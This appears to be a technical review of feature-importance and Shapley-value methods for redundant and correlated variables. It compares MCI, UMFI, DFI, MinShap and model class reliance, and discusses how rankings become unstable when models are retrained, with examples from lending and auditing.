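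The Hi-Fi rule instead treats the 0.211 bits that each reading adds to the other as unique, which leaves 0.320 bits shared and none joint. Among all decompositions without negative parts, Hi-Fi gives the least shared and joint information and the most unique. In the example with one shared bit and one XOR bit, it therefore gives each variable one unique bit and no shared information, while BROJA correctly gives one shared bit and one joint bit.

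Van Santen and colleagues show that some conclusions hold under any rule that separates shared from unique information without producing negative amounts. For example, if one variable carries more information than the other, at least the difference must be unique to it. With three or more variables, disagreement over how to define the parts is harder to resolve because no definition can satisfy all the commonly proposed requirements.

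### InstaSHAP and redundant interactions

*INSTASHAP* (Enouen and Liu, 2025) looks for redundancy in a model's output instead of its error. It uses the conditional expectations described earlier to divide the output into a term for each variable and each combination of variables. In the earlier example, the model returns x1, and X1 and X2 are standard normal with correlation ρ. The expected output is x1 given only x1, and ρx2 given only x2. Adding these counts the shared signal twice, so the pair's term is a correction of −ρx2.

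If instead X1 and X2 are independent and the model returns their product, knowing either value alone doesn't change the expected output, so the pair's term is the whole product. Enouen and Liu classify an interaction as redundant if its term has a negative covariance with the model's output and synergistic if the covariance is positive. The covariance is −ρ² in the first example and +1 in the second. There is still only one covariance per combination of variables, so redundancy and synergy between the same variables can cancel too.

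Shapley values hide the distinction because they divide each interaction term equally among its variables. In the example where the model returns x1, X2 gets ρx2 minus half of ρx2, which is the ρx2/2 given earlier. A user who sees only the final scores cannot tell whether a variable's credit came from its own effect, a redundant interaction or a synergistic one.

InstaSHAP trains an additive model whose terms directly give the Shapley values. During training, it hides random sets of variables by leaving their terms out of the sum, and fits the remaining terms to the expected output given the visible variables. The trained model produces explanations in a single pass. The method needs good estimates of conditional expectations, and an additive model with few interaction terms may be unable to represent the original model. Enouen and Liu found a large accuracy gap between additive models and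 deep networks when classifying bird images.

They recommend checking for such a gap before trusting Shapley values, and consider the values generally trustworthy if an additive model matches the original model's accuracy. This check can miss redundancy completely. If the outcome equals X1 and X2 is an exact copy of X1, an additive model predicts perfectly, yet the Shapley values still split the signal between X1 and X2. The check can fail because, as they prove, some additive models contain interactions under this definition when variables are correlated.

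### Using the lowest and highest gain

*Assessing high-order effects in feature importance via predictability decomposition* (2024) introduced Hi-Fi as a method for scoring variables. It measures how much adding a variable to different sets of other variables reduces the model's error, retraining the model each time. The smallest reduction is the variable's unique part. The redundant part is the reduction when the variable is used alone minus the smallest reduction. The synergistic part is the largest reduction minus the reduction when the variable is used alone.

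If two inputs are exact copies of a signal with variance 1, each explains 1 unit of variance on its own and nothing more once the other is known. Each copy therefore has a redundant part of 1, and its unique and synergistic parts are 0. Hi-Fi can also show that a variable is redundant with one variable and synergistic with another, whereas these effects might cancel out in a single score. It requires retraining the model many times, and the results depend on the kind of model.

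*The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues, 2026) avoids retraining by filling in hidden values from other cases. Its version, Stochastic Hi-Fi, describes how one trained model uses its inputs. Suppose X1 and X2 are exact copies with variance 1 and the outcome equals both. If the model returns X1, then X1 gets a unique part of 2 and no redundant part. If the model returns the average, and the method fills in both hidden values from the same case, each copy gets a unique part of 0.5 and a redundant part of 1. Neither result shows that one could drop either copy and retrain the model without loss.

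On the XOR of three independent bits, the method correctly gives each variable only a synergistic part. Existing pairwise scores give either zero or misleading values of ±1/4, because no pair of bits carries any information about the class. Aghilar and colleagues also applied the method to ten attention heads (components that move information between words) in the language model GPT-2, on the task of completing a sentence with the right person's name. A head that detects repeated words and one that continues earlier patterns had a redundancy score of 0.226 and a synergy score of zero, which suggests that either could partly replace the other.

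The redundant part can include interference between heads as well as shared signal. One head improved the result by 0.153 when it was the only one active but made it worse by 1.214 in its least favourable combination, so its redundant part was 1.368, far more than it contributed alone. Aghilar and colleagues interpret the negative unique part as a sign that the head acts as a backup, but it could also reflect interference.

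Finding the lowest and highest gains exactly means checking every subset. Ten heads have only 1,024 subsets, but larger problems require sampling, which can make a variable's unique part look too large. In the exam example, the total is fully redundant only when all ten section scores are known. A random subset of the sections has a one in 1,024 chance of containing all ten, so a small sample could easily miss the redundancy.

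## Measures built to credit shared signal

Hi-Fi reports a variable's smallest and largest gains separately. Other measures combine such gains into a single score, designed so that a useful variable doesn't lose credit when it has a copy. Some give every copy full credit, which protects each copy's rank, but the scores no longer add up to what the variables explain together. Others divide the credit by a fixed rule, which can preserve the total but lowers each copy's score as the number of copies grows.

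### Scoring a variable by its largest gain

Marginal contribution importance (MCI) is the largest gain a variable brings to any set S of the others:

MCI(i) = max over S of [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

In *Marginal Contribution Feature Importance*, Catav, Fu and colleagues (2021) designed a measure for scientists who train models only to learn about the world. As in SPVIM, v(S) is the accuracy of the best possible model that uses only the features in S.

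If X2 is an exact copy of X1, X1 adds nothing to any set that contains X2. Its largest gain therefore comes from a set without X2, so its score is the same as before X2 was added. By symmetry, X2 gets the same score. The other variables keep their scores, because adding a copy to a set that already contains the original changes nothing.

Catav and colleagues give an example with three coin flips in which the class is X1 AND (X2 OR X3) and v(S) is information in bits. The table shows their Shapley values and the MCI scores that follow from the formula.

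| Variable | Shapley value | Shapley value with three extra copies of X1 | MCI, with or without the copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1 (each copy) | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| X2 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| X3 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.25 |

Copying X1 moves it from first place to last under Shapley values but not under MCI. The MCI scores add up to 1.25 bits without the copies and 3.5 bits with them, although all the variables together carry only 0.95 bits. Each score may come from a different set of variables, so MCI can count the same information several times. Interactions also cause this excess, so it doesn't measure redundancy. For example, when the class is X1 XOR X2, each variable scores 1 bit, although there is only 1 bit to explain.

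Catav and colleagues derive MCI from three axioms:

- Marginal contribution: a variable's score is at least what it adds to all the others, which is its LOCO score.
- Elimination: removing other variables from the data can never raise a variable's score.
- Minimalism: the scores are the lowest that satisfy the first two axioms.

To prove that only MCI satisfies all three axioms, suppose a variable adds the most to a set S. If every other variable outside S is deleted, S contains all the remaining others, so by the first axiom the variable's score is at least its gain over S. By the second, the elimination axiom, restoring the deleted variables can't lower that score. Any score that satisfies both axioms is therefore at least the largest gain, and minimalism makes it exactly that. MCI gives redundant variables full credit because the elimination axiom doesn't let a copy lower the original's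 score, so anyone who thinks a redundant variable deserves less credit would reject that axiom.

In one of their simulations, the outcome was 3A + 2B + C, and the data held twelve near-copies of A, four of B and one of C. MCI ranked the near-copies of A first and C last, while Shapley values reversed the order. A accounts for nine units of the outcome's variance, but Shapley values split them among twelve variables, so each gets only 0.75, while C's single variable gets one full unit.

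Scoring each variable by how accurately it predicts on its own worked just as well in that simulation, and nearly matched MCI at ranking known breast cancer genes among 50 candidates. These two tests show the harm that near-copies do to Shapley values, but they don't show a need to search over sets of variables. A third test does show that need. The class was the sign of the product of three variables, so no variable predicted it alone, and the data included extra near-copies of the first variable. Single-variable scores were useless here, while MCI gave the three variables and the near-copies similar scores.

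Catav and colleagues also studied the records of 7,889 patients with bloodstream infections. Adding five blood measurements correlated with the red blood cell count raised that count's rescaled MCI score by 32% and lowered its Shapley value by 46%.

### Credit for unrelated variables

Taking the largest gain can give credit to a variable that has no association with the outcome. In *Inherent Inconsistencies of Feature Importance*, Harel, Obolski and Gilad-Bachrach (2022) give an example in which smoking causes cancer and leads people to chew gum, and doctors recommend gum for earache. A researcher has data on gum, earache and cancer, but not on smoking. Earache alone does not help predict cancer. Among people who chew gum, however, those without earache are more likely to be smokers, so earache improves a prediction that already uses gum.

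MCI therefore gives earache a positive score, which is correct for predicting cancer from these two variables but misleading for finding out what is associated with cancer.

Harel and colleagues also prove that global MCI scores are not, in general, the average of local ones, even if each global v(S) is the average of the local values. Suppose that in half the cases X1 adds 1 when used alone and nothing once we know X2, and in the other half the reverse. X1's local score is then 1 in every case, but its global score is ½, because its average gain is ½ whether or not we already know X2.

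### Removing the other variables' dependence on the one scored

Ultra-marginal importance (UMFI) also gives copies full credit, but it avoids the search for the best set. *Ultra-marginal Feature Importance* (Janssen, Guan and Robeva, 2023) first transforms the other variables to make them independent of the variable being scored. The score is how much that variable improves prediction when added to the transformed ones. An ideal transformation uses no outside data and loses no information, meaning that the transformed variables and the scored one together predict the outcome as well as the original variables did.

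The simplest version predicts each of the other variables from the scored one by linear regression and keeps only the residuals. An exact copy of the scored variable has a residual of zero, so it can't reduce that variable's credit. A second version uses optimal transport, which can also remove some nonlinear dependence.

Janssen and colleagues tested the linear and optimal transport versions of UMFI on y = x1 + x2, where x1 and x2 are independent with variance 1. They added x3, a near-copy of x1, and x4, an irrelevant variable. When UMFI scores x1, the residual of x3 is pure noise, so x1 should get its full variance of 1, the same as x2. Over 100 simulations with 1,000 cases each, the linear version gave x1 and x2 roughly equal scores, while MCI and the optimal transport version scored x2 slightly higher than x1.

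MCI also gave some importance to x4, while both versions of UMFI gave it almost none. The exact MCI score of x4 is zero, because x4 adds nothing to any set of the other variables. But MCI takes the largest estimate across all eight sets of the other three variables, and the largest of eight noisy estimates tends to be positive. This bias can grow quickly with more variables, since each one doubles the number of sets.

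A second simulation had the structure of the earache example. An observed variable x3 was the sum of x2, which was unrelated to the outcome, and a hidden variable S, which almost determined the outcome. MCI gave more than half the total importance to x2 and another unrelated variable, while UMFI gave them almost none. When UMFI scores x2, it first subtracts x2's part from x3, which leaves approximately S. Adding x2 then improves the prediction very little.

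MCI can also miss interactions between correlated variables. In a third simulation, x1 and x2 were correlated and had an extra joint effect that x3 and x4 lacked. Because x2 supplies part of x1's signal, x1's largest gain may come from adding it to a set without x2, and that gain doesn't include the joint effect. MCI scored all four variables about equally, while UMFI scored x1 and x2 higher than x3 and x4.

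Janssen and colleagues prove that, for normally distributed data, the linear version satisfies the elimination axiom and its existing scores don't change when redundant variables are added. If the data also contain no accidental cancellations, the linear version gives a positive score only to variables that affect the outcome, result from it or share a cause with it.

In other settings, two ideal transformations can give different scores. Suppose the class is a coin flip, X1 is another coin flip, and X2 = X1 XOR the class. X2 is already independent of X1, so we can leave it unchanged, and X1 then adds one full bit and scores 1. But we could also transform X2 into X1 XOR X2, which is also independent of X1 and loses no information. The transformed variable equals the class, so X1 adds nothing and scores 0.

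UMFI's practical advantage is speed. In one hour it could score 3,000 to 4,000 variables, while exact MCI could score 19 and an approximation 130. On breast cancer data in which Janssen and colleagues shuffled the values of 40 genes, the approximate MCI gave all 40 a positive median score, while linear UMFI gave 39 of them a median of zero. However, UMFI's scores varied more between runs. On a hydrology dataset with more shared information, neither version of UMFI fully removed the dependence between variables.

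### Dividing credit through independent variables

Du, Roeder and Wasserman developed a method that can divide the credit, in *Disentangled Feature Importance* (DFI). It has three steps:

1. Map the original variables to an equal number of independent ones, Z1 to Zp. These are latent variables, which nobody measures directly. By default, DFI uses optimal transport to find a mapping that changes the standardised values as little as possible on average, with some randomness added to make the solution unique.
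2. Score each latent variable by its LOCO target, which is how much the best prediction varies when the other latent variables are fixed. Since the latent variables are independent, none can stand in for another.
3. Pass each latent score back to the original variables. A variable's share depends on the square of how fast it changes as the latent variable changes.

The formula is simplest for a linear outcome and normally distributed variables with variance 1. Let Σ be their correlation matrix and R the symmetric matrix whose square is Σ. The original variables are then X = RZ, and if they have weights β₁ to βₚ, the scores are

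score of Zj = (Σₗ Rⱼₗβₗ)²

score of Xl = Σⱼ Rⱼₗ² · (score of Zj)

The squares in each row and in each column of R add up to 1, so passing the scores back preserves their total, the explained variance. Genizi proposed the same decomposition for linear regression in 1993.

For example, suppose the outcome equals X1, and X2 has correlation ρ with it. R has a on its diagonal and b off it, with a² + b² = 1 and 2ab = ρ. The latent variables score a² and b². Passing these scores back to the inputs gives X1 a score of a⁴ + b⁴ = 1 − ρ²/2 and X2 2a²b² = ρ²/2. At ρ = 0.8 the scores are 0.68 and 0.32, and as ρ approaches 1 both approach ½.

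These are also the SPVIM scores. The two methods agree for two standardised normal variables and a linear outcome, whatever the weights. DFI therefore splits credit among copies as SPVIM does, giving each of k copies 1/k of it. DFI avoids training a model on many subsets of the variables, and in the paper's timings it was much faster than estimating Shapley values by sampling.

### How the mapping changes the answer

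A different mapping can turn DFI into a full-credit method. If X1 and X2 both equal U, we can let Z1 be U and Z2 be unrelated noise. Both variables then change one for one with Z1, so each gets credit for the entire signal. Du and colleagues accept that the results depend on the mapping and describe DFI as a family of measures. They compare the choice of mapping to the choice of baseline in other methods, and recommend reporting which mapping was used.

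Some mappings give results that are hard to defend. In another of the paper's examples, U is standard normal, X2 = U, and X1 is U² rescaled to have variance 1. If the outcome is X2 plus noise, X1 doesn't help predict the average outcome, because U² doesn't determine the sign of U. Yet with Z1 = U, the paper's formula gives X1 a score of 2 and X2 a score of 1, because X1 changes faster with U on average.

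The default mapping also gave credit to such a variable in a simulation where the outcome was 5X1 plus noise and X2 was 3X1² plus noise. Du and colleagues argue that X2 is useful because it reduces uncertainty about the size of X1. But X2 isn't useful under squared error, because the best prediction from X2 alone is the same for every case.

DFI did better in a simulation closer to the linear formula. The outcome was again 5X1 plus noise, but X2 had a correlation of 0.8 with X1, and eight other variables were irrelevant. The formula gives X1 a score of 17 and X2 a score of 8, out of 25, while LOCO's exact scores are 9 and 0. With 2,000 cases, DFI and Shapley values were both highest for X1 and somewhat lower for X2.

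The paper also applies DFI to data on HIV-1 resistance to the antibody VRC01. The data contain 611 samples and 832 variables in 14 groups. A group's score is the sum of its members' scores. The highest-scoring groups described the region where the antibody binds, sites that vary with it, and nearby sugar attachments. CD4 binding sites and exposed surface sites also had significant scores.

An earlier analysis by Williamson and colleagues, using a different measure, pointed to the same biology. This agreement supports the relevance of these groups, but it can't show that DFI divided the credit among them correctly, because nobody knows the true division. Du and colleagues also acknowledge that the mapping is difficult to estimate with more variables than samples.

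### Decorrelated LOCO

Another way to prevent correlation from shrinking a variable's score is to calculate the score as if the variable were independent of all the others. *Decorrelated Variable Importance* (Verdinelli and Wasserman, 2021) does this for LOCO scores. It keeps the rule that best predicts the outcome, but averages over cases in which the variable takes values unrelated to the rest.

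In a linear model, decorrelated LOCO gives a variable with weight b a score of b²Var(X), half its permutation importance. The score doesn't fall as the correlation rises. In the simulation with a correlation of 0.8, the exact scores are 25 for X1 and 0 for X2. It therefore restores credit to a variable that affects the outcome, but gives none to a correlated variable that only carries the same information.

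Crediting shared signal widens the confidence intervals. As two variables become more alike, the data contain fewer cases that separate their effects. Exact copies leave no such cases, so the rules x1, ½x1 + ½x2 and 10x1 − 9x2 fit equally well but give X1 scores of 1, ¼ and 100 times its variance.

Verdinelli and Wasserman return to this case in *Feature Importance* (2023). They argue that the data can't determine the variable's importance, and that any confidence interval would be infinitely long. This is more informative than LOCO's zero, but it doesn't help someone who has to rank the variables.

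### MinShap: the smallest gain

MinShap uses the same gains as the Shapley value but takes the smallest instead of the average. It is meant to detect redundancy, so it gives no credit for shared signal. Zheng and Raskutti illustrate it with a chain in which X1 influences X2, X2 influences X3, and X3 influences the outcome Y. Each step adds independent noise of variance 1, and X1 also has variance 1. The table shows how much of Y's variance each variable explains when it is added in its turn.

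| Order | X1 | X2 | X3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1, X2, X3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X1, X3, X2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| X2, X1, X3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| X2, X3, X1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| X3, X1, X2 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| X3, X2, X1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| **Smallest (MinShap)** | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | 1/3 | 5/6 | 11/6 |
| **Largest (MCI)** | 1 | 2 | 3 |

X1 and X2 add nothing once we know X3, so MinShap keeps only X3. The Shapley value and MCI also credit X1 and X2 for the information they carry about X3.

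A MinShap score of zero is meant to show that a variable adds nothing once all the others are known. This requires a condition that Zheng and Raskutti call null monotonicity, which says that a variable that adds nothing to one set must also add nothing to any larger set. XOR breaks this condition, so both of its variables score zero. The paper's assumptions exclude such exact cancellations. The condition also fails in the earache example, where earache becomes useful only once we know about gum. Exact copies satisfy the condition when they are the only useful variables, but both still score zero, as they do with LOCO.

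In simulations with 3,000 cases and 20 variables, MinShap selected the relevant variables more accurately than LOCO and more consistently across runs. With few cases, MinShap missed more relevant variables and LOCO did better. The smallest of many noisy estimates tends to be too low, which is the reverse of MCI's problem.

On red wine data, MinShap selected the same four variables in all five training sets, while LOCO's selections varied. Prediction errors were almost identical. On California house prices, using random forests, MinShap selected three variables and LOCO selected seven. MinShap's shorter list raised the squared error from 0.320 to 0.346, so some of the variables it discarded were useful.

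### Credit for variables the model ignores

One objection to full or divided credit is that a variable can score highly even if the trained model never uses it. Suppose the outcome and the model's output both equal X1, and X2 is either an exact copy of X1 or has a correlation of 0.8 with it. The table gives the exact scores for X1 and X2 when both are normally distributed with variance 1.

| Measure | X1 and X2, correlation 0.8 | X1 and X2, exact copies |
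|---|---|---|
| MCI | 1 and 0.64 | 1 and 1 |
| UMFI, linear version | 1 and 0.64 | 1 and 1 |
| DFI, using R | 0.68 and 0.32 | ½ and ½ |
| Decorrelated LOCO | 1 and 0 | Undetermined |
| MinShap | 0.36 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

MCI, UMFI and DFI all assign importance to X2, although the model doesn't use it. If another model returned x2 instead, the scores for exact copies would not change, because the measures are defined by the best possible predictions rather than by any one trained model.

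Catav and colleagues reply that they want to explain the data. They describe a scientist who studies what determines workers' salaries, using age, education, experience, gender and last salary. A model may rely almost entirely on last salary, which already reflects the other variables. An explanation of the model should then give last salary most of the credit, but the scientist would still want to know that education matters.

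Harel and colleagues show that one score can't explain both the data and a model of it. If the data record height in centimetres and in inches, an explanation of the data has to treat the two equally, but an explanation of a lasso model that uses only one has to reflect that choice. They prove that if a Shapley value always gave the same scores for the data as for a perfectly accurate model, it would have to give every variable zero.

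The reply therefore works for a scientist, although a variable's information about an outcome is not evidence that the variable causes it. It doesn't help someone who wants a short list of variables, and Catav and colleagues warn against using MCI for that because it ranks every copy as highly as the original. Du and colleagues likewise say that a high DFI score doesn't make a variable indispensable.

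The reply also doesn't help an auditor who needs to know whether a particular model relies on a forbidden variable. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (DFI) lists auditing among its applications, but it defines its scores by the best possible predictor and uses the trained model only to estimate that predictor. If a lender's model ignores an applicant's sex but uses a variable correlated with it, DFI can give sex a positive score. The score would be the same if the lender switched to an equally accurate model that used sex directly.

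## Rankings that change when the model is retrained

When a lender retrains a model on the same data, the new model may be just as accurate but use its variables differently. If two variables, X1 and X2, are near-copies, random choices in training can determine which one the model relies on. An explanation may then correctly rank X1 above X2 for one model and reverse that order for the next.

When two inputs are highly correlated, a model loses little accuracy by relying on only one of them. Suppose X1 and X2 have variance 1 and correlation r, and the best prediction is ½X1 + ½X2. A model that returns X1 alone has a mean squared error (1 − r)/2 higher. The increase is 0.25 when r = 0.5 but 0.005 when r = 0.99, and noise in the test data could easily hide an increase that small.

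### The range of reliance among good models

Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after Kurosawa's 1950 film in which four witnesses give different accounts of the same event. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, turned it into a measure. They define a model's reliance on a variable as its error after shuffling that variable divided by its error before. A value of 1 means no reliance, and 2 means that shuffling doubles the error. (Subtracting the two errors instead gives permutation importance.)

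They then choose a class of models, a reference model and a tolerance ε, and keep every model in the class whose expected error is at most ε above the reference model's. Model class reliance is the range from the lowest to the highest reliance among these models.

In the example above, let the tolerance be 0.005 and the reference be the best model. For linear models, the ranges for X1 are:

| Correlation | Weight of X1 | Permutation importance of X1 |
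|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.42 to 0.58 | 0.40 to 0.61 |
| 0.9 | 0.34 to 0.66 | 0.24 to 0.85 |
| 0.99 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1.99 |

The best model gives X1 a score of 0.5 in every row. At a correlation of 0.99, that score is almost no help in predicting how much another good model would rely on X1.

With exact copies, the tolerance can be zero. If the outcome equals both X1 and X2, any model of the form wx1 + (1 − w)x2 is always right, and X1 has a permutation importance of 2w². If the class limits the sum of the squared weights to 1, w can take any value from 0 to 1, so the importance of X1 can range from 0 to 2, the full score it would have alone. Without such a limit, weights such as 10 and −9 are also allowed, and the importance has no upper limit.

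If the lower end of a variable's range is high, every good model in the class relies on that variable. If the upper end is low, dropping the variable does little harm to performance. Exact copies X1 and X2 meet neither condition. Both ranges start at zero, but the models that ignore X1 are the ones that rely fully on X2.

Fisher and colleagues recognise that redundancy widens the range of reliance, and they also define a version of the range based on conditional importance. If one input is an exact copy of another, every model's conditional reliance on it is zero, so this second range shrinks to zero.

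The range can be hard to calculate. Fisher and colleagues give practical methods for linear and kernel models but leave neural networks as an open problem. *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023) adds that resampling the data can change the range considerably. It proposes estimating the whole distribution of a variable's importance over good models and resampled datasets, which can be summarised by its mean or middle half.

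### Why no ranking can meet three reasonable conditions

A range leaves open how to rank the variables. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, consider three conditions that one might want a ranking to meet:

- Faithful: if a model gives one variable a higher score than another, the ranking puts that variable higher.
- Stable: the ranking is the same for every model.
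- Complete: for every two variables, the ranking puts one above the other, with no ties.

They prove that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete if two models order some pair of variables differently. Suppose one model scores X1 above X2 and another scores X2 above X1. A complete ranking has to put one of them higher, say X1. A stable ranking keeps X1 higher for both models, so it is unfaithful to the model that scores X2 higher. Putting X2 higher would be unfaithful to the other model.

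The proof applies to any importance score, including Shapley values. It assumes only that the two models disagree, and does not depend on correlation or accuracy. Its practical importance depends on when and how often good models disagree.

Suppose swapping X1 and X2 leaves the joint distribution of the data unchanged. If one model scores X1 higher, swapping its two inputs gives a model that is exactly as accurate but scores X2 higher. If the learning algorithm also treats the variables alike and never gives them equal scores, each order has a probability of one half, so any fixed order disagrees with the scores of half the models.

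Caraker and colleagues state this result for any positive correlation, but the argument also requires the two variables to be interchangeable in the data. In their simulations, with correlations from 0.5 to 0.95, boosted trees changed the order of the two variables in about half of comparisons when both had an effect of 1, but never when the effects were 1.5 and 0.5.

The simulations do not establish how large a difference between the effects is enough to keep the ranking stable. At a correlation of 0.9 and a difference of 0.2, the flip rate is 48% in one of the paper's tables and zero in another.

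The theorem also requires that scores never tie. It does not apply to ridge regression, which gives exact copies identical weights every time, so retraining never ranks one copy above the other.

Caraker and colleagues also claim that conditional Shapley values have the same problem when two variables have equal effects and symmetric causal roles. That holds only if some model gives the variables different conditional scores, which never happens when they are exact copies. The paper's experiment doesn't test the claim, because it used the SHAP software's "interventional" setting, which relies on independent draws.

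### How unequal the scores become

The size of the gap between two near-copies depends on the learning algorithm, so Caraker and colleagues need more assumptions to analyze it. They checked their proofs with the proof assistant Lean. The main theorem requires only its premise, while the other results use up to 16 axioms. The check guarantees that the results follow from the axioms, but not that real algorithms satisfy them.

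In gradient boosting, each tree corrects the errors left by the earlier ones. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026) proposes that, as a result, whichever correlated variable the algorithm happens to choose first gains an advantage that builds up over many trees. Giving each tree only a random subset of the variables weakens this effect but doesn't remove it.

Caraker and colleagues turn the idea into a formula. Once the trees use X1, the part of X2 that X1 cannot predict has variance 1 − r². They assume that the trees split on the two variables in the proportion 1 to 1 − r². With 100 splits and a correlation of 0.95, X1 gets about 91 and X2 about 9. If each variable's importance is also proportional to its number of splits, the ratio of their scores is

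1/(1 − r²)

This ratio grows without limit as the variables get closer to being exact copies of each other. The table compares the formula with averages over 30 runs of XGBoost, a boosting program, on simulated data with two groups of five correlated variables. The measured ratios of split counts were much smaller than those from the formula.

| Correlation | Formula | Trees with one split | Trees of depth 3 | Trees of depth 6 |
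|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.32 | 1.26 | 1.67 |
| 0.7 | 1.96 | 1.42 | 1.24 | 1.74 |
| 0.9 | 5.26 | 1.99 | 1.30 | 1.90 |
| 0.95 | 10.26 | 2.16 | 1.32 | 2.03 |

One reason may be that using X1 removes some of its signal. Suppose the outcome is X1 + X2 and the first step subtracts c times X1. The remaining error has covariance 1 + r − c with X1 and 1 + r − rc with X2, so X2 is the better choice for the next step. This pulls the two variables back towards equal use.

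Caraker and colleagues instead point out that a single split captures only part of a variable's signal. For a normally distributed variable, the best split captures 2/π of the variance, or about 64%. They replace r² in the formula with αr², and an α of 0.60 fits the one-split trees well. In trees of depth 3, however, the ratio barely changes with the correlation.

The assumption that importance is proportional to split counts is also rough. In models of the breast tumour data, the importance per split varied between variables by about 35% of its average for one-split trees and 66% for trees of depth 6. The formula therefore estimates the size of the gap poorly, although this does not affect the main theorem.

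For the lasso, Caraker and colleagues give an infinite ratio at any positive correlation because they assume that it keeps only one variable from each group. The lasso can do this with exact copies and often does with near-copies, but not always. If two variables have the same covariance t with the outcome and a correlation r below 1, a lasso with unlimited data and penalty strength λ < t gives both the weight (t − λ)/(1 + r), so the ratio is 1.

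In a random forest, each tree grows independently, so no variable can build up an advantage from one tree to the next. Caraker and colleagues argue informally that the ratio for interchangeable variables approaches 1 as the number of trees T grows, with deviations of about 1/√T. The order can still change between forests, because even a tiny gap puts one variable first. If one near-copy happens to fit the training data slightly better, adding trees will not remove that advantage.

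### How often the order changes

Caraker and colleagues trained 50 XGBoost models on the breast tumour data to measure how rankings change, ordering the 30 measurements by their average absolute Shapley values. A pair's flip rate is close to 0% if the models nearly always agree on which measurement ranks higher, and 50% if they split evenly. The largest perimeter and largest area of the nuclei had a correlation of 0.98 and a flip rate of 48%. Average area and the average number of concave points had a correlation of 0.82 but a flip rate of 2%, because their importance differed more.

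Of the 435 pairs, 162 had flip rates above 10%. That number fell to 102 when every model had the same training and test cases and only the random choices in training varied. When the researchers also turned off XGBoost's random sampling of cases and variables, all 50 models gave identical rankings.

Neural networks were less stable, with 380 unstable pairs. To check whether error in estimating the Shapley values caused this, Caraker and colleagues explained one network 20 times with different background samples. Only 47 pairs then had flip rates above 10%.

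They also surveyed 77 public datasets, mostly from a standard collection for comparing learning algorithms. For each dataset, they:

1. found all pairs of variables with a correlation above 0.5 in absolute value;
2. trained 20 XGBoost models with different random seeds, each made of 50 trees of depth 4;
3. ranked the variables by average absolute Shapley value on the same 500 cases;
4. counted the dataset as unstable if, for any of these pairs, more than 10% of the models gave the less common order.

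Of the 77 datasets, 71 had at least one such pair and 52 (68%) were unstable. The unstable share was 35% among datasets with fewer than 20 variables and 93% among the rest.

The 68% is the share of datasets with at least one unstable pair. A dataset counts even if neither variable in the pair matters much, and datasets with more variables have more pairs that could qualify. The survey covered only correlated pairs. Uncorrelated variables of similar importance can also change places, so the figure does not show how much of the instability comes from redundancy.

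Caraker and colleagues call 68% a conservative lower bound, because a test with 20 models would detect a pair with a true rate of 10% only 32% of the time. But the test can also err in the other direction, since a pair with a true rate of 5% has a 7.5% chance of exceeding the threshold. If a dataset had 20 such pairs that varied independently, there would be a 79% chance that at least one exceeded it.

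### Averaging scores over many models

One remedy is to train about 25 models with different random seeds and average each variable's importance over them. This method is called DASH, and *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* describes a fuller version that also makes the models deliberately diverse. The averaging changes only the explanation, and the predictions still come from the original model.

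Averaging over M models divides the variance of a score by M. Suppose the difference between two variables' scores has mean Δ and standard deviation σ across models. If the differences are roughly normal, keeping the chance of the wrong order to 5% takes about

M = 2.71 σ²/Δ²

This gives 11 models when Δ is half of σ. For the perimeter and area measurements, Δ is about 0.15σ, so about 120 models are needed. With 25 models, the flip rate for that pair was still 30%. The paper reports a rate of zero with 50, but only 50 models existed, so there was no second, independent average to compare. In a simulation with correlations from 0.5 to 0.9, averaging 25 models lowered the flip rate within correlated groups from 16–19% to 3–4%.

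If two variables are interchangeable, Δ is zero and no number of models will settle their order. Their average importance will still differ slightly by chance, so the method needs a rule for ties. Caraker and colleagues divide the average difference by its standard error, σ/√M, and recommend reporting a tie if the result is below 1.96. A tie may just mean that there were too few models to detect a difference. With enough models, the rule would separate two variables whose importance differs by a trivial amount.

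Averaging scores across models avoids the incomplete ranking that ties leave, but the average does not describe the one model in use. Suppose half the models use x1 and the other half use x2, its exact copy. The average gives each variable half the credit, although every model ignores one of them. The average is the better choice for someone who wants to know what the training procedure tends to produce. Someone debugging the model in use needs that model's own scores, and Caraker and colleagues suggest reporting them alongside the average with a warning.

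Averaging doesn't restore the importance that copies lose by sharing credit, either, so Caraker and colleagues recommend also reporting the group's total.

### Explaining a refused loan

In the United States, lenders must give the main reasons for refusing credit. Caraker and colleagues consider a lender whose model uses income and debt-to-income ratio, which are often strongly correlated. The top reason could be low income or high debt relative to income, depending on the random seed.

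For example, suppose we standardise both variables and code them so that higher values mean more risk. An applicant is 2 standard deviations above average on the income variable and 1.9 above on the debt ratio. Model A gives them weights of 0.8 and 0.2, model B gives them 0.2 and 0.8, and the lender refuses anyone with a total above 1.5. The applicant's Shapley values, with hidden values filled in independently, are:

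| | Model A | Model B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 1.60 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Debt-to-income ratio | 0.38 | 1.52 | 0.95 |
| Total | 1.98 | 1.92 | 1.95 |

Both models refuse the loan, but for different main reasons. Caraker and colleagues would report the two variables as joint reasons, which would stay the same after retraining. But if the lender used model A, income contributed four times as much as the debt ratio to the decision. The applicant wouldn't learn this from the joint reason, which describes what models trained on this data tend to do.

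Their simulations suggest that such reversals can be common. In one simulation, five kinds of income had correlations of 0.7 with each other, and 25 models assessed 10,000 applications. For 43% of refused applicants, the top reason for refusal depended on which model was used.

High correlation alone did not have this effect. In another simulation, income and debt-to-income ratio had a correlation of 0.99 but changed places only 8% of the time, compared with an even split in the paper's opening example. In real data on 32,581 loans from Lending Club, an online lender, none of the three correlated pairs was unstable. Age and length of credit history, for instance, had a correlation of 0.86, but age was about three times as important.

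### Audits for proxies of protected traits

An auditor may want to know whether a model relies on a proxy, a variable such as postcode that can stand in for a protected trait such as race. Caraker and colleagues argue that if postcode and income are correlated and about equally important, an audit that compares their ranks will flag postcode for half of random seeds. Two audits of separately trained models would then disagree half the time.

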